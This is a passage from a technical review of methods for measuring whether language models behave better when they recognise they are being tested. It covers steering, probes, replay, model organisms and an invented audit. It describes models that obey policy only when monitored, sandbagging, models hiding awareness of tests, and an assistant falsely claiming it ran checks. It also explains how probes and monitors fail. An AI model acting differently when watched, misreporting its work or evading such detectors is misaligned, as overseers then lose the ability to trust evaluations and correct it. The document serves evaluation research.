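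Published results allow a rough estimate of how much of a known gap resampling recovers. UK AISI studied a simple version of the type-hint organism, which wrote type hints in about 70% of its answers when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was deployed, so the true gap is −58 points. Whenever the organism's reasoning mentioned a test, UK AISI resampled it until the mention disappeared. This would lower the overall rate of type hints to roughly 40%, a change of −30 points, or about half of the gap. Telling the organism to answer without reasoning lowered the rate to about 25%, which recovers more of the gap but also changes how the model does the task.

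Even a gap deliberately built into a model is known only for the prompts on which someone measured it. Most other ways of telling the same model that it was being evaluated or deployed produced a much smaller difference in its behavior.

The analyst must not know the true gap, because they may be tempted to keep adjusting the layer and strength until the estimate matches it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a strict blind test of methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. A red team of three or four people trains the models and chooses the tasks, trying to defeat the detection methods. A blue team of the same size investigates without knowing which models are which. To win, the blue team must assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every model that sandbags and at most 50% for every model that doesn't. It must also support each accusation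 with evidence that a referee finds clear enough. If this test were adapted to calibrate gap estimates, the blue team would submit a number and an interval instead of a credence.

### An organism that marks the tests it recognises

Type hints reveal that a model recognises a test only when it is writing code. Donnelly and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign when it recognises a test, a signal that works in any subject and responds to ordinary cues in the prompt. They taught this habit with about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional "X100" series of models that prints the sign. Afterwards, the trained model printed the sign but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers had another model edit those passages out, then trained the first model to prefer the edited reasoning.

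The organism printed the sign much less often on safety tests than on exam questions when it was told in the prompt that it was an X100 model. It almost never printed the sign in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, even when it was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, so it is of little use for calibrating methods meant for agents.

The researchers tried to suppress the sign with a sentence in the prompt and with a steering vector. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign. The last column is the fall in that percentage under steering divided by the fall under the sentence "not an evaluation". This ratio assumes that the rate under that sentence is the organism's rate in deployment.

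| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation | Recovery by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 0.1 | 9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 | 21% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 41% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 96% |
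| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 95% |

Steering removed nearly all of the signs where they were rare, but few where the organism almost always recognised the test. Steering that works on mildly suspicious prompts may therefore fail on the most recognisable tests. The recovery figures are only approximate. The documents taught the organism a rule about being evaluated, so a sentence denying the evaluation may simply switch off that rule. The researchers also chose the steering strength partly using other WildChat prompts, which may favour the WildChat row.

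Telling the model organism that it was deployed had very little effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. An evaluator who states the context in the prompt should therefore say explicitly that the model is not being tested.

### Reading recognition from activations

Instead of changing a model's apparent belief, an evaluator can try to detect it. A linear probe takes the activation $a$ at one layer and computes

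$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect activations from prompts labelled as test or deployment and choose $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ matches the labels. The model itself stays frozen. A simpler kind of probe uses the difference between the two average activations as $w$, which is the same subtraction that produces a steering vector. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing.

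The section sign lets researchers check a probe against what the organism recognised in each response, not only the source of the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of detector, the Jacobian Lens and an Activation Oracle. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The researchers asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They built every detector on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign means. They then applied the detectors to activations from before the sign appeared. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each.

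| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, and no detector did better than chance on Triggers. Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of many versions and reading positions tried on the same prompts. The BBH results are also suspect, because a detector could score well just by detecting the first word of the prompt. Whether a BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

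A median AUC of 0.72 is far too low for checking individual transcripts. If the scores for aware and unaware responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC will catch only about 20% of the aware responses when it wrongly flags 5% of the unaware ones.

The vector that steered the organism best had a median AUC of 0.49 as a probe, which is about chance. An evaluator therefore cannot treat successful steering as evidence that a direction detects recognition.

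Probes did better in the study by Montoya and colleagues, who trained them on test and deployment prompts unrelated to coding and applied them to type-hint organisms. After resampling had removed every detected mention of a test, the probes still scored 0.81 on the Nemotron organism's responses and 0.71 on the Qwen organism's. The difference from Donnelly's results is probably partly due to the task. Montoya's prompts were designed to resemble either tests or deployment, whereas Donnelly's detectors had to predict which of many similar prompts the organism would treat as a test.

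Another detector uses the model's output probabilities. Aranguri calculated how likely a model was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary in its reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, this score separated the harmful requests in FORTRESS from WildChat prompts with an AUC of 0.79, using one response per prompt. Counting how often the model said it might be being tested across 100 responses gave 0.75. But the score depends on how inclined the model is to write such a sentence, so training that suppresses the sentence would lower the score even if the model recognised tests as well as before.

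### Why a probe may read the format

Probes can score well without detecting whether a model believes it is being tested, because tests and real requests look different. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context and format independently, using four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, everyday chatbot requests, everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational lines from a test dataset. She trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

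| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Everyday requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The probe had been trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and everyday requests, and it had learned to recognise their layout. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to formality. Training on all four kinds of prompt fixed the errors, but the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise those collections.

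Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any prompt from two sets of harmful requests as an evaluation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had reported that their probes correctly classified current safety tests. Both results can be right, since the models and training prompts differed, but how a probe classifies a safety test depends on how its builders trained it.

The prompts used to score a probe can have the same flaw. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that a classifier that only counts words separates the two classes in a standard set of 400 labelled prompts with an AUC of 0.993. On four models, directions built from randomly flipped labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, so a useful probe has to score higher than such directions.

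### How the signal changes with scale

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal of test recognition grows with size according to a power law. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reanalyzed this result, and subtracting the boost from picking each model's best layer lowered the correlation with size only from 0.60 to 0.56. But in four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on how the prompts used to build the probe described tests and deployment. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. A trend found with one wording is therefore weak evidence about how recognition grows with size.

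Larger models may also use different evidence to judge whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether prompts were tests, and had a grader sort their reasons. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters. At around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and models more often cited a known benchmark or considered why someone would ask.

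A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. A second analysis, which measured how much each word of the prompt pushed two Phi-3 models towards answering "evaluation", gave results consistent with the stated reasons. The most influential 5% of words accounted for about 70% of this effect in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one.

Steering also worked better on the larger models. It changed the answer from "evaluation" to "deployment" on 17.5% of prompts for the smallest Gemma model and 39.0% for the largest. A changed answer doesn't imply that the model's behaviour changed, but the results suggest that a recovery measured on a small organism may not carry over to a large model. Prompt editing could also look more effective on a small organism that recognises tests by their layout than it would be on a model that understands the situation.

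### Separating recognition from the response to it

A direction built from an organism's behaviour can represent what the model recognises, how it responds, or both. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* therefore splits the usual steering direction into "context probes", which track the situation, and "behaviour probes", which track the choice of action. Steering an organism with a context probe built from implicit signs of testing made it act more as it did in tests, without a proportional rise in remarks about being tested. So recognising a test can change the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't verbalize it. Combining steering with the removal of directions suggested that the remarks also reinforce the change in behaviour in this organism, whereas in QwQ-32B they mostly seemed to be a by-product.

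Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, found that the type-hint organism also responded to steering with reasoning switched off. But the organism often reasoned anyway, so they had to discard 17% of those responses, and 60% in a related comparison. Discarding that many may leave an unrepresentative sample, so they recommend blocking the token that starts the reasoning.

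*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* then tried nine steering strategies on Kimi K2.5, a model without a deliberately planted gap. Four copied the vectors in Anthropic's assessments. Of these, only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector raised awareness when applied in one direction and lowered it in the other, but it reduced harm at every strength. The study suggests that this vector captures the verbalization of awareness rather than harmfulness. However, a vector that reduces harm even when it suppresses awareness cannot reveal misbehaviour that awareness was holding back. Because Kimi K2.5's true gap is unknown, these experiments do not measure how much of it any of the nine strategies recovers.

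### A gap that grew in training

The model organisms so far learned their habits from text that describes or demonstrates them. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a gap without such text. They first trained Kimi K2.6 on documents describing an AI that wants to help as many people as possible over time and treats rules as means to an end. They then trained it on example tasks that showed how monitoring works, in which the AI acted the same whether or not anyone was watching.

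Next they used reinforcement learning in three settings where a company policy made the model less helpful. In one, a sales agent had to push a paid plan on users who needed only the free one. The agent had a file indicating whether anyone was monitoring the session. The reward was based on task quality and obedience to the policy. Because every training session was monitored, always obeying the policy earned the same reward as obeying it only when monitored.

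Their measure, the oversight flip, is the rate of obedience when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored. If disobedience is the unwanted behaviour and unmonitored sessions stand for deployment, the flip equals the observation gap. Within 20 training steps, it rose from 10 to 95 points in the sales setting, from 1 to 61 in a coding setting, and from 18 to 43 in a setting where the model had to withhold answers on sensitive topics.

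The researchers found almost no evaluation awareness before or after this training, whether they looked for it in the model's reasoning or asked the model. But the model treated oversight as a reason to obey in its reasoning in 92–100% of the monitored sessions where it obeyed, up from 2–26% before reinforcement learning. A grader looking only for remarks about tests would have missed nearly all of this. An awareness contrast would have had almost no such remarks to compare, even with a gap of 95 points.

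The starting traits mattered a great deal. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without them showed no such behaviour in two of the three settings and only some in the third. Before reinforcement learning, however, the control's flip in the sales setting was 35 points, compared with the organism's 10. Builders therefore need to measure the gap even in models meant to have none, since a model can have a gap that nobody deliberately introduced.

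The result reproduced fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on the Nemotron models. The gap carried over between the three settings, which resemble one another, but not to separate tests of self-preservation. In some runs the gap had begun to shrink with further training, so it might disappear in a longer run.

Invariance training could have the same weakness, because the developer sets up both conditions it compares. A model that behaves consistently whenever it thinks it is being watched would earn full reward, and it could still behave differently when it thinks it is unwatched. *Training Natural Schemers* did not test this, but its model organism shows how a reward can leave such a policy in place.

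### From organisms to real models

A planted gap may be unusually easy to find. Africa (2026), in *Model Organisms of Eval Awareness*, warns that training directly on demonstrations can put the whole habit along one or a few directions. Such a habit is easy to steer and break, whereas evaluation awareness in leading models probably has a more complicated structure. He favours training on documents, which gives the model a fact to act on instead of a reflex. Researchers could check his concern by counting how many directions they must remove to close the gap in model organisms produced in different ways.

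If planted gaps are easier to find than natural ones, failure on an organism is more informative than success, because a method that cannot find a simple planted gap is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. But a planted gap can also be hard to find for reasons that may not apply to real models. In Donnelly's organism, the section sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that it was looking at a test question, and was slightly less common where the original model expressed suspicion of the user's intentions. A probe that detects suspicion of a safety test could therefore score badly on this organism and still work on a real model.

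An evaluator also cannot correct an estimate from a real model by dividing it by the recovery measured on an organism. If steering finds a 2-point gap in a real model, the recoveries of 9% to 96% calculated above would put the true gap anywhere from about 2 to 22 points, and those recoveries all come from one organism. Before using such a correction, researchers should check that recoveries on several kinds of organism predict the recovery on a kind they left out.

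### What a calibration set should contain

A useful set would vary everything that might affect recovery:

- Gaps of several sizes, including zero, sizes near the equivalence margin, and cases where the model behaves worse in tests.
- Organisms from different base models and training methods, some as large as the models that developers want to audit.
- Unwanted behaviours that matter in deployment, such as lying about tools, in long agent tasks as well as chats.
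- Recognition that survives the loss of obvious cues. Africa suggests finding transcripts that the organism confidently misjudges, rewriting them without the cues it relied on, and training on the results until accuracy on unseen sources stops rising.
- A graded record of belief. Africa would have the organism print its estimated probability of being in a test, which would let researchers check detectors against degrees of suspicion. Training a model to report this may also make the belief easier to detect than usual.
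- Gap-free models that have had as much unrelated fine-tuning as the organisms.

The number of gap-free models limits how precisely a method's false-alarm rate can be estimated. If a method raises no false alarms on 20 such models, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 models with no false alarms. Repeating a recipe with different random seeds is an easy way to get more model organisms. In the setting with sensitive topics, four runs of the same reinforcement learning produced gaps from 26 to 71 points. But models from one recipe resemble each other, so they count as fewer independent cases.

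The most important organisms for checking invariance training are those that have been through it and kept a hidden gap. Builders would make these by taking organisms with a known gap and applying methods such as BCT or training against remarks about tests. They would then remeasure the gap with testing and deployment cues that they had kept out of the training and away from the analysts. The hidden-gap cases would be the organisms that had stopped mentioning tests but still responded to these cues. Organisms whose gap had closed would be just as useful, because without them an analyst could score well by assuming that every model that doesn't mention tests has a hidden gap.

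A method's recovery on the original organism may be a poor guide to its recovery after such training. Suppose the true gap is 12 points before training and 9 after, and that deleting remarks about tests reveals 10 points before and 1 after. Recovery falls from 83% to 11%. An evaluator who assumed that it had stayed at 83% would estimate the remaining gap as 1.2 points instead of 9.

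## A worked audit that combines the methods

The case and figures in this section are invented. A company's assistant can run code and search the web. It sometimes tells users it has checked something, such as whether a script runs, when it has not. The company has given the assistant invariance training, and an outside auditor has to decide whether the training closed the observation gap.

The auditor sets an equivalence margin of 1 percentage point before seeing any data. The company supplies 10,000 messages, each from a different user, in conversations it kept out of the training. Each message becomes a replay, which keeps the original conversation, and a matched test, which puts the same request into the company's usual test format. The checkpoints from before and after the training answer every version once, so each arm has 10,000 runs.

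A grader decides whether a response claims a check, and a program searches the tool log for it.

### The main comparison

| | Matched tests | Replays | Gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points | 3.55 to 4.45 |
| After training | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.24 to 0.76 |

The standard error of the gap after training is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.015 \times 0.985 + 0.010 \times 0.990}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.00157,$$

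or 0.157 points, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way. It lies wholly inside the margin, so the trained model passes the equivalence test. It also excludes zero, so a small gap remains. The earlier checkpoint was far outside the margin, which means that the pass reflects a change and not a gap that was always small.

Some of the narrowing would have happened without any gain in consistency. The training halved the rate of false claims in tests. If it had also halved the rate in replays, the gap would have fallen from 4.0 to 2.0 points just because false claims had become rarer. The gap fell further, from 2.0 to 0.5 points, because the model now makes false claims 1.5 times as often in replays as in tests, down from three times as often before training.

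The margin is generous for a behaviour this rare. It was a sixth of the replay rate before training and is two-thirds of it now. With a margin of a fifth of the current replay rate, or 0.3 points, the model would not pass.

The result also depends on how accurately replay reproduces deployment. If the true deployment rate were 1.75% instead of 1.5%, the upper end of the interval would be just above 1 point. When Williams and colleagues replayed recent private conversations, the rates they measured differed from the real ones by an average factor of 1.75. If the replays in this audit underestimated the deployment rate by that factor, the true rate would be 2.6% and the gap would be 1.6 points. The auditor therefore needs evidence that this company's replays are more accurate than that.

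### The missing remarks

Before training, the model mentioned being tested in 30% of the matched tests. After training, it did so in 3%, or 300 of 10,000 runs. At the overall rate of 1.0%, those 300 runs should contain about three false claims, but chance could easily produce anywhere from one to six. The awareness contrast can therefore no longer detect a difference of the size that matters here. More runs would narrow the estimate, but they would not show whether the model suspected a test in the other 9,700 runs without mentioning it.

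The model may suspect tests less often, or it may suspect them just as often but say so less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always verbalize its awareness.

Stopping the remarks cannot by itself explain the main result. If that were the training's only effect, the model would still make false claims in 2.0% of tests and 6.0% of replays. The fall in remarks is therefore not evidence that the training failed, but it leaves the auditor with one fewer way to check that the training worked.

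### What steering adds

The auditor then uses the awareness vector to steer the trained model towards deployment during the matched tests, and its rate of false claims rises from 1.0% to 3.0%. The auditor repeats the tests with 20 random vectors of the same length, running each 500 times, and finds an average rate of 2.6%. Disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction therefore accounts for 1.6 of the 2.0 percentage points, and the awareness vector adds the other 0.4.

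This is close to the 0.5-point gap from replay, but the agreement means little. If the random vectors' true rates vary with a standard deviation of half a point, a 90% interval for the 0.4-point effect runs from about −0.5 to 1.3 points. That range includes zero, the gap from replay, and effects outside the margin, so steering neither supports nor undermines the main result. The auditor should repeat the steering at a lower strength, since a strength at which irrelevant vectors more than double the misbehaviour is probably too high.

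Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead adjusted the strength of each vector until all of them changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B had a larger average effect than any of 320 random directions. They also built 320 directions from the original prompt pairs, randomly choosing whether to reverse each pair. Four of these had larger effects than the vector, enough for it to fail their preset threshold.

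All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the awareness vector, with cosine similarities above 0.8. This control kept much of what it was supposed to remove, so an auditor who uses one like it should publish its cosine similarity to the awareness vector.

### A verdict the auditor could sign

The trained model falsely claimed to have done a check in 1.5% of responses in replays of recent conversations, and in 1.0% in recognisable tests of the same tasks. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.24 to 0.76 points, lies within the 1-point margin that the auditor set in advance. Before training, the difference was 4.0 points. The rate of false claims is still about a third lower in the tests than in the replays, and the audit does not establish that the model has stopped recognising tests or that its behaviour no longer depends on recognising them. The result covers only this behaviour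 in the kinds of traffic sampled. It would not hold if the true rate in deployment were above about 1.7%, and the company will measure that rate after release.

The auditor claims equivalence between tests and replays because that is what they measured. To extend the claim to deployment, they need production data from the trained model.

### What each method needs

The table includes methods this auditor did not use. The fourth column gives the error to expect in a model that has had invariance training.

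| Method | What it compares | Assumption | Likely bias after invariance training | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production rates | Real traffic and tests | Same mix of tasks and same grader errors | Either way from task mix; too low if the reasoning reveals less | The developer; business customers for their own traffic |
| Replay | Real requests replayed and in test form | The model takes replays for real use | Too low if the model recognises replays | The developer for private logs; anyone for public chats |
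| Awareness contrast | Runs without and with remarks about testing | Silent runs are unaware, and nothing else separates the groups | Towards zero as remarks disappear | Anyone who can read the reasoning |
| Edited reasoning | Continuations with and without a statement about testing | The model accepts the edit, and the belief depends on the words | Towards zero if recognition is silent | The developer; anyone for open-weight models |
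| Steering | The awareness vector and control vectors | Beyond the controls' effect, the vector changes only the belief | Towards zero if the representation moved; too high if the vector weakens caution | The developer; anyone for open-weight models |
| Probes | Activations in tests and in deployment | The probe reads recognition, not layout | Misses recognition if the representation moved | The developer; anyone for open-weight models |
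| Consistency-trained copy | The original model and the copy on the same tests | The copy differs only in how it responds to signs of a test | Either way: other changes raise false alarms, and poor generalisation hides a gap | Anyone with permission to fine-tune |

A probe estimates recognition, so it can help explain a gap but cannot measure one.

Williams and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence about deployment comes from replaying production data, which only developers have. The auditor therefore depends on the developer for the most important comparison.

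As a safeguard, the company can give the auditor a digital fingerprint of every eligible conversation before the auditor chooses a random sample. Luo and colleagues similarly recorded a fingerprint of each steering direction before they looked at any results from the confirmation stage. Fingerprints would not reveal conversations the company left off the list, so the auditor also needs to know how the company decided which conversations were eligible.

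### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

Several clean results are reassuring if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance of a hidden gap, and each of three methods misses such a gap 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. One clean result lowers the chance to 13%. Three lower it to about 1% if the misses are independent. But if two-thirds of each method's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss the gap together, three clean results are little better than one, lowering the chance only to 9%.

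The methods in the table share several such causes. The awareness contrast, edits to the reasoning and counts of remarks all depend on the model writing down its suspicions. When remarks fall from 30% of runs to 3%, all three methods weaken. If an auditor finds no effect with any of them, that is roughly as much evidence as a single null result.

Replay, matched tests and steering in this audit also share a grader. The tool log shows whether the model ran a check, but the grader has to decide whether the response claimed one. If training teaches the model to write "this should now work" instead of "I ran it and it works", the grader would flag fewer responses in every arm and all the rates and gaps would shrink, even though users may be misled just as often. People would have to label a sample of unflagged responses from both checkpoints to detect this.

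The evaluators' idea of what a test looks like also affects nearly every method, because they use it to build matched tests, choose prompts for the steering vector and train the probe. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* points out that a model can behave differently in tests without identifying them with certainty. It can respond to anything that systematically correlates with testing, including regularities in the prompts or differences in noise. If the model responds to something that tests and replays share, such as a simulated tool that always replies instantly, it will behave equally well in both. The gap between them will be near zero, and a steering vector built from sentences about AI evaluators may not affect the model's response to that cue.

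Using several detectors of unverbalized awareness does not necessarily help. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds on the same set of prompts, and all three did little better than chance.

Methods differ most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Tool logs, steering vectors and production data gathered after release have little in common, so one result from each is stronger evidence than five results from different ways of reading the model's reasoning.

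### When the methods disagree

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model has or lacks. A model could stop mentioning tests and stop changing its behaviour because of them, but still be able to identify them when asked. The auditor needs an experiment that distinguishes between the possible reasons for the disagreement.

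Suppose replay had shown the same 0.5-point gap, but gentler steering had raised the test rate to 5.0% while the control vectors left it at 1.2%. The model may recognise replays without saying so and behave well in them too, the steering vector may make the model careless, or suspicion of being tested may restrain the model in real use as well.

Anthropic suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 may consider whether it is in a test as part of how it recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would also do so in realistic conditions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, quotes this suggestion and adds that it should not be difficult to test.

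Steering the replays would not show which of the three explanations is right, because misbehaviour should rise under all of them. The auditor would learn more from a limited release, in which the company gives the trained model to a small random share of users and software compares each claimed check with the tool log before the user relies on it. If the model has been behaving better in replays and its real rate of misbehaviour is near 5%, about 530 conversations of each kind are enough to distinguish that rate from 1.5% with 90% power.

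If the production rate is also near 1.5%, the tests predict behaviour in deployment well enough for now. The auditor should still find out whether the vector causes carelessness, for example by measuring ordinary mistakes on tasks that offer no temptation to cheat. If the model's restraint comes from suspecting that ordinary use is a test, it could weaken as later versions get better at recognising genuine users.

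The opposite pattern calls for a different experiment. Suppose the model made false claims in 4.0% of replays and 1.0% of matched tests, but neither steering nor inserted statements about testing changed its behaviour. The interventions may have failed to change whether the model believes it is being tested, or the gap may have nothing to do with that belief. In replays, the simulated tools reproduce the timeouts and lost connections of the original sessions, whereas the tools in the company's test format always work. When a tool fails, the model may claim to have done a check that it could not do.

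To find out, the auditor can extend the design of the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by varying the signs of a test and the tool failures independently on the same tasks:

| | Tools always work | Tools fail as in the original sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a test | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| No signs of a test | 1.3% | 4.0% |

Here, tool failures add about 2.7 points to the rate, while signs of a test lower it by only about 0.3 to 0.4. Users' tools fail too, so the failures are part of the task and the company should add them to its tests. More invariance training would not help much. If the rate had depended mainly on signs of a test, the auditor would know that steering and editing had missed a real effect, and could rebuild the vector from the trained checkpoint.

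### A consistency-trained copy as a warning

Imran and colleagues propose using consistency training as a diagnostic instead of applying it to the released model. The developer copies the model and trains the copy so that its behaviour in test-like contexts matches the original's behaviour in deployment-like ones. The developer then runs both models on the same safety test. If the original behaves much better than the copy, the original may have been responding to signs that it was being tested.

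In the invented case, the developer could have done this before any invariance training. The original model made false claims in 2.0% of matched tests and 6.0% of replays, so a copy that had learned to act in tests as the original does in deployment should make false claims in roughly 6% of tests. Suppose the copy makes them in 5.2%. That is 3.2 points above the original's rate in tests, which would be a strong hint of the real 4.0-point gap, even though the auditor has measured behaviour only in tests.

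Imran and colleagues warn that their proposed method can produce false positives. As with steering, it is hard to ensure that the training changed only the response to signs of a test. The copy may also have become less careful or more inclined to please, and either could raise its rate of false claims. They would therefore treat a difference only as a flag, perhaps together with other methods, and not as proof that the original games its tests.

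A control copy trained on pairs of identical prompts, like the controls in their sycophancy experiments, can reveal some of these false positives. If the control made false claims in 2.6% of tests, fine-tuning would account for 0.6 of the 3.2 points. The control cannot reveal side effects of the consistency objective, such as learning to disregard useful facts along with the signs of a test.

The flag can also fail to appear. The copy learns only from the contexts that the developer calls deployment-like, so if the original already treats those as tests, the copy will learn the original's good behaviour. The copy may also become consistent only on the kinds of prompt used in training.

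Imran and colleagues worry about the same failure in released models. Consistency training doesn't remove whatever pressure led a model to behave better in tests, and the model may learn to look consistent only when someone is checking. For now, they recommend keeping the trained copy alongside the model that users get, which stays unchanged. Their rate-matching method requires only sampling from a model and fine-tuning it, so an outside auditor could run it without seeing the model's activations.

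### What to fix in advance

An audit with this many methods offers many chances to choose a convenient result. Before the runs begin, the auditor should write down:

- The exact definition of the behaviour, the grader's prompt, and how many responses people will label to check it.
- The margin, in points and as a share of the deployment rate.
- The period the conversations come from, the traffic left out, and the number of runs.
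- The comparison that decides the verdict. Here it is replay against matched tests, and no other result can turn a failure there into a pass.
- The rule for choosing steering layers and strengths, and the number and type of control vectors.
- The conditions for stopping early, and the treatment of unusable runs.

The number of controls has to be calculated because it limits how small the p-value can be. Luo and colleagues used 100 control directions of each type in an early screen and 320 in the full audit. With 100, the smallest possible corrected p-value was about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01.

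As a positive control, they also tested a steering vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed all their tests in two models. Without such a check, a failure could just mean that the tests are impossible to pass. A gap audit can use a model organism with a known gap for the same purpose.

### What to publish

The auditor should publish enough information for readers to reach their own verdict, including all four rates with their counts, the share of runs that mention testing, and the rate under every steering vector, including the controls. The report should also give the grader's error rates in each arm, the share of real traffic the sample represents, and the deployment rate at which the verdict would change. After release, the company should publish the measured production rate, whether or not it matches the replays.

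The report should also include failed and abandoned runs, as Luo and colleagues did with theirs. Their automatic judge agreed poorly with human raters, scoring 0.56 where 1 is perfect agreement, so they presented the results that relied on it as descriptive only.

How researchers handle corrections matters as much as the frozen plan. After Williams and colleagues had seen the outcomes of their GPT-5.4 forecasts, they discovered that they had registered one of GPT-5.2's production rates as 74 per 100,000 responses when it was 267.7. Replay had scored better on average than the assumption that nothing would change, though not significantly, but it scored worse once they used the correct rate. They published both sets of results. They also fixed an error that had weakened the forecasts based on OpenAI's older benchmark, which reduced replay's advantage over those forecasts. The p-value for that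 advantage rose from 0.006 to 0.047, still below the usual threshold, but they advised readers not to treat the result as confirmatory because they had made the correction after seeing the data.
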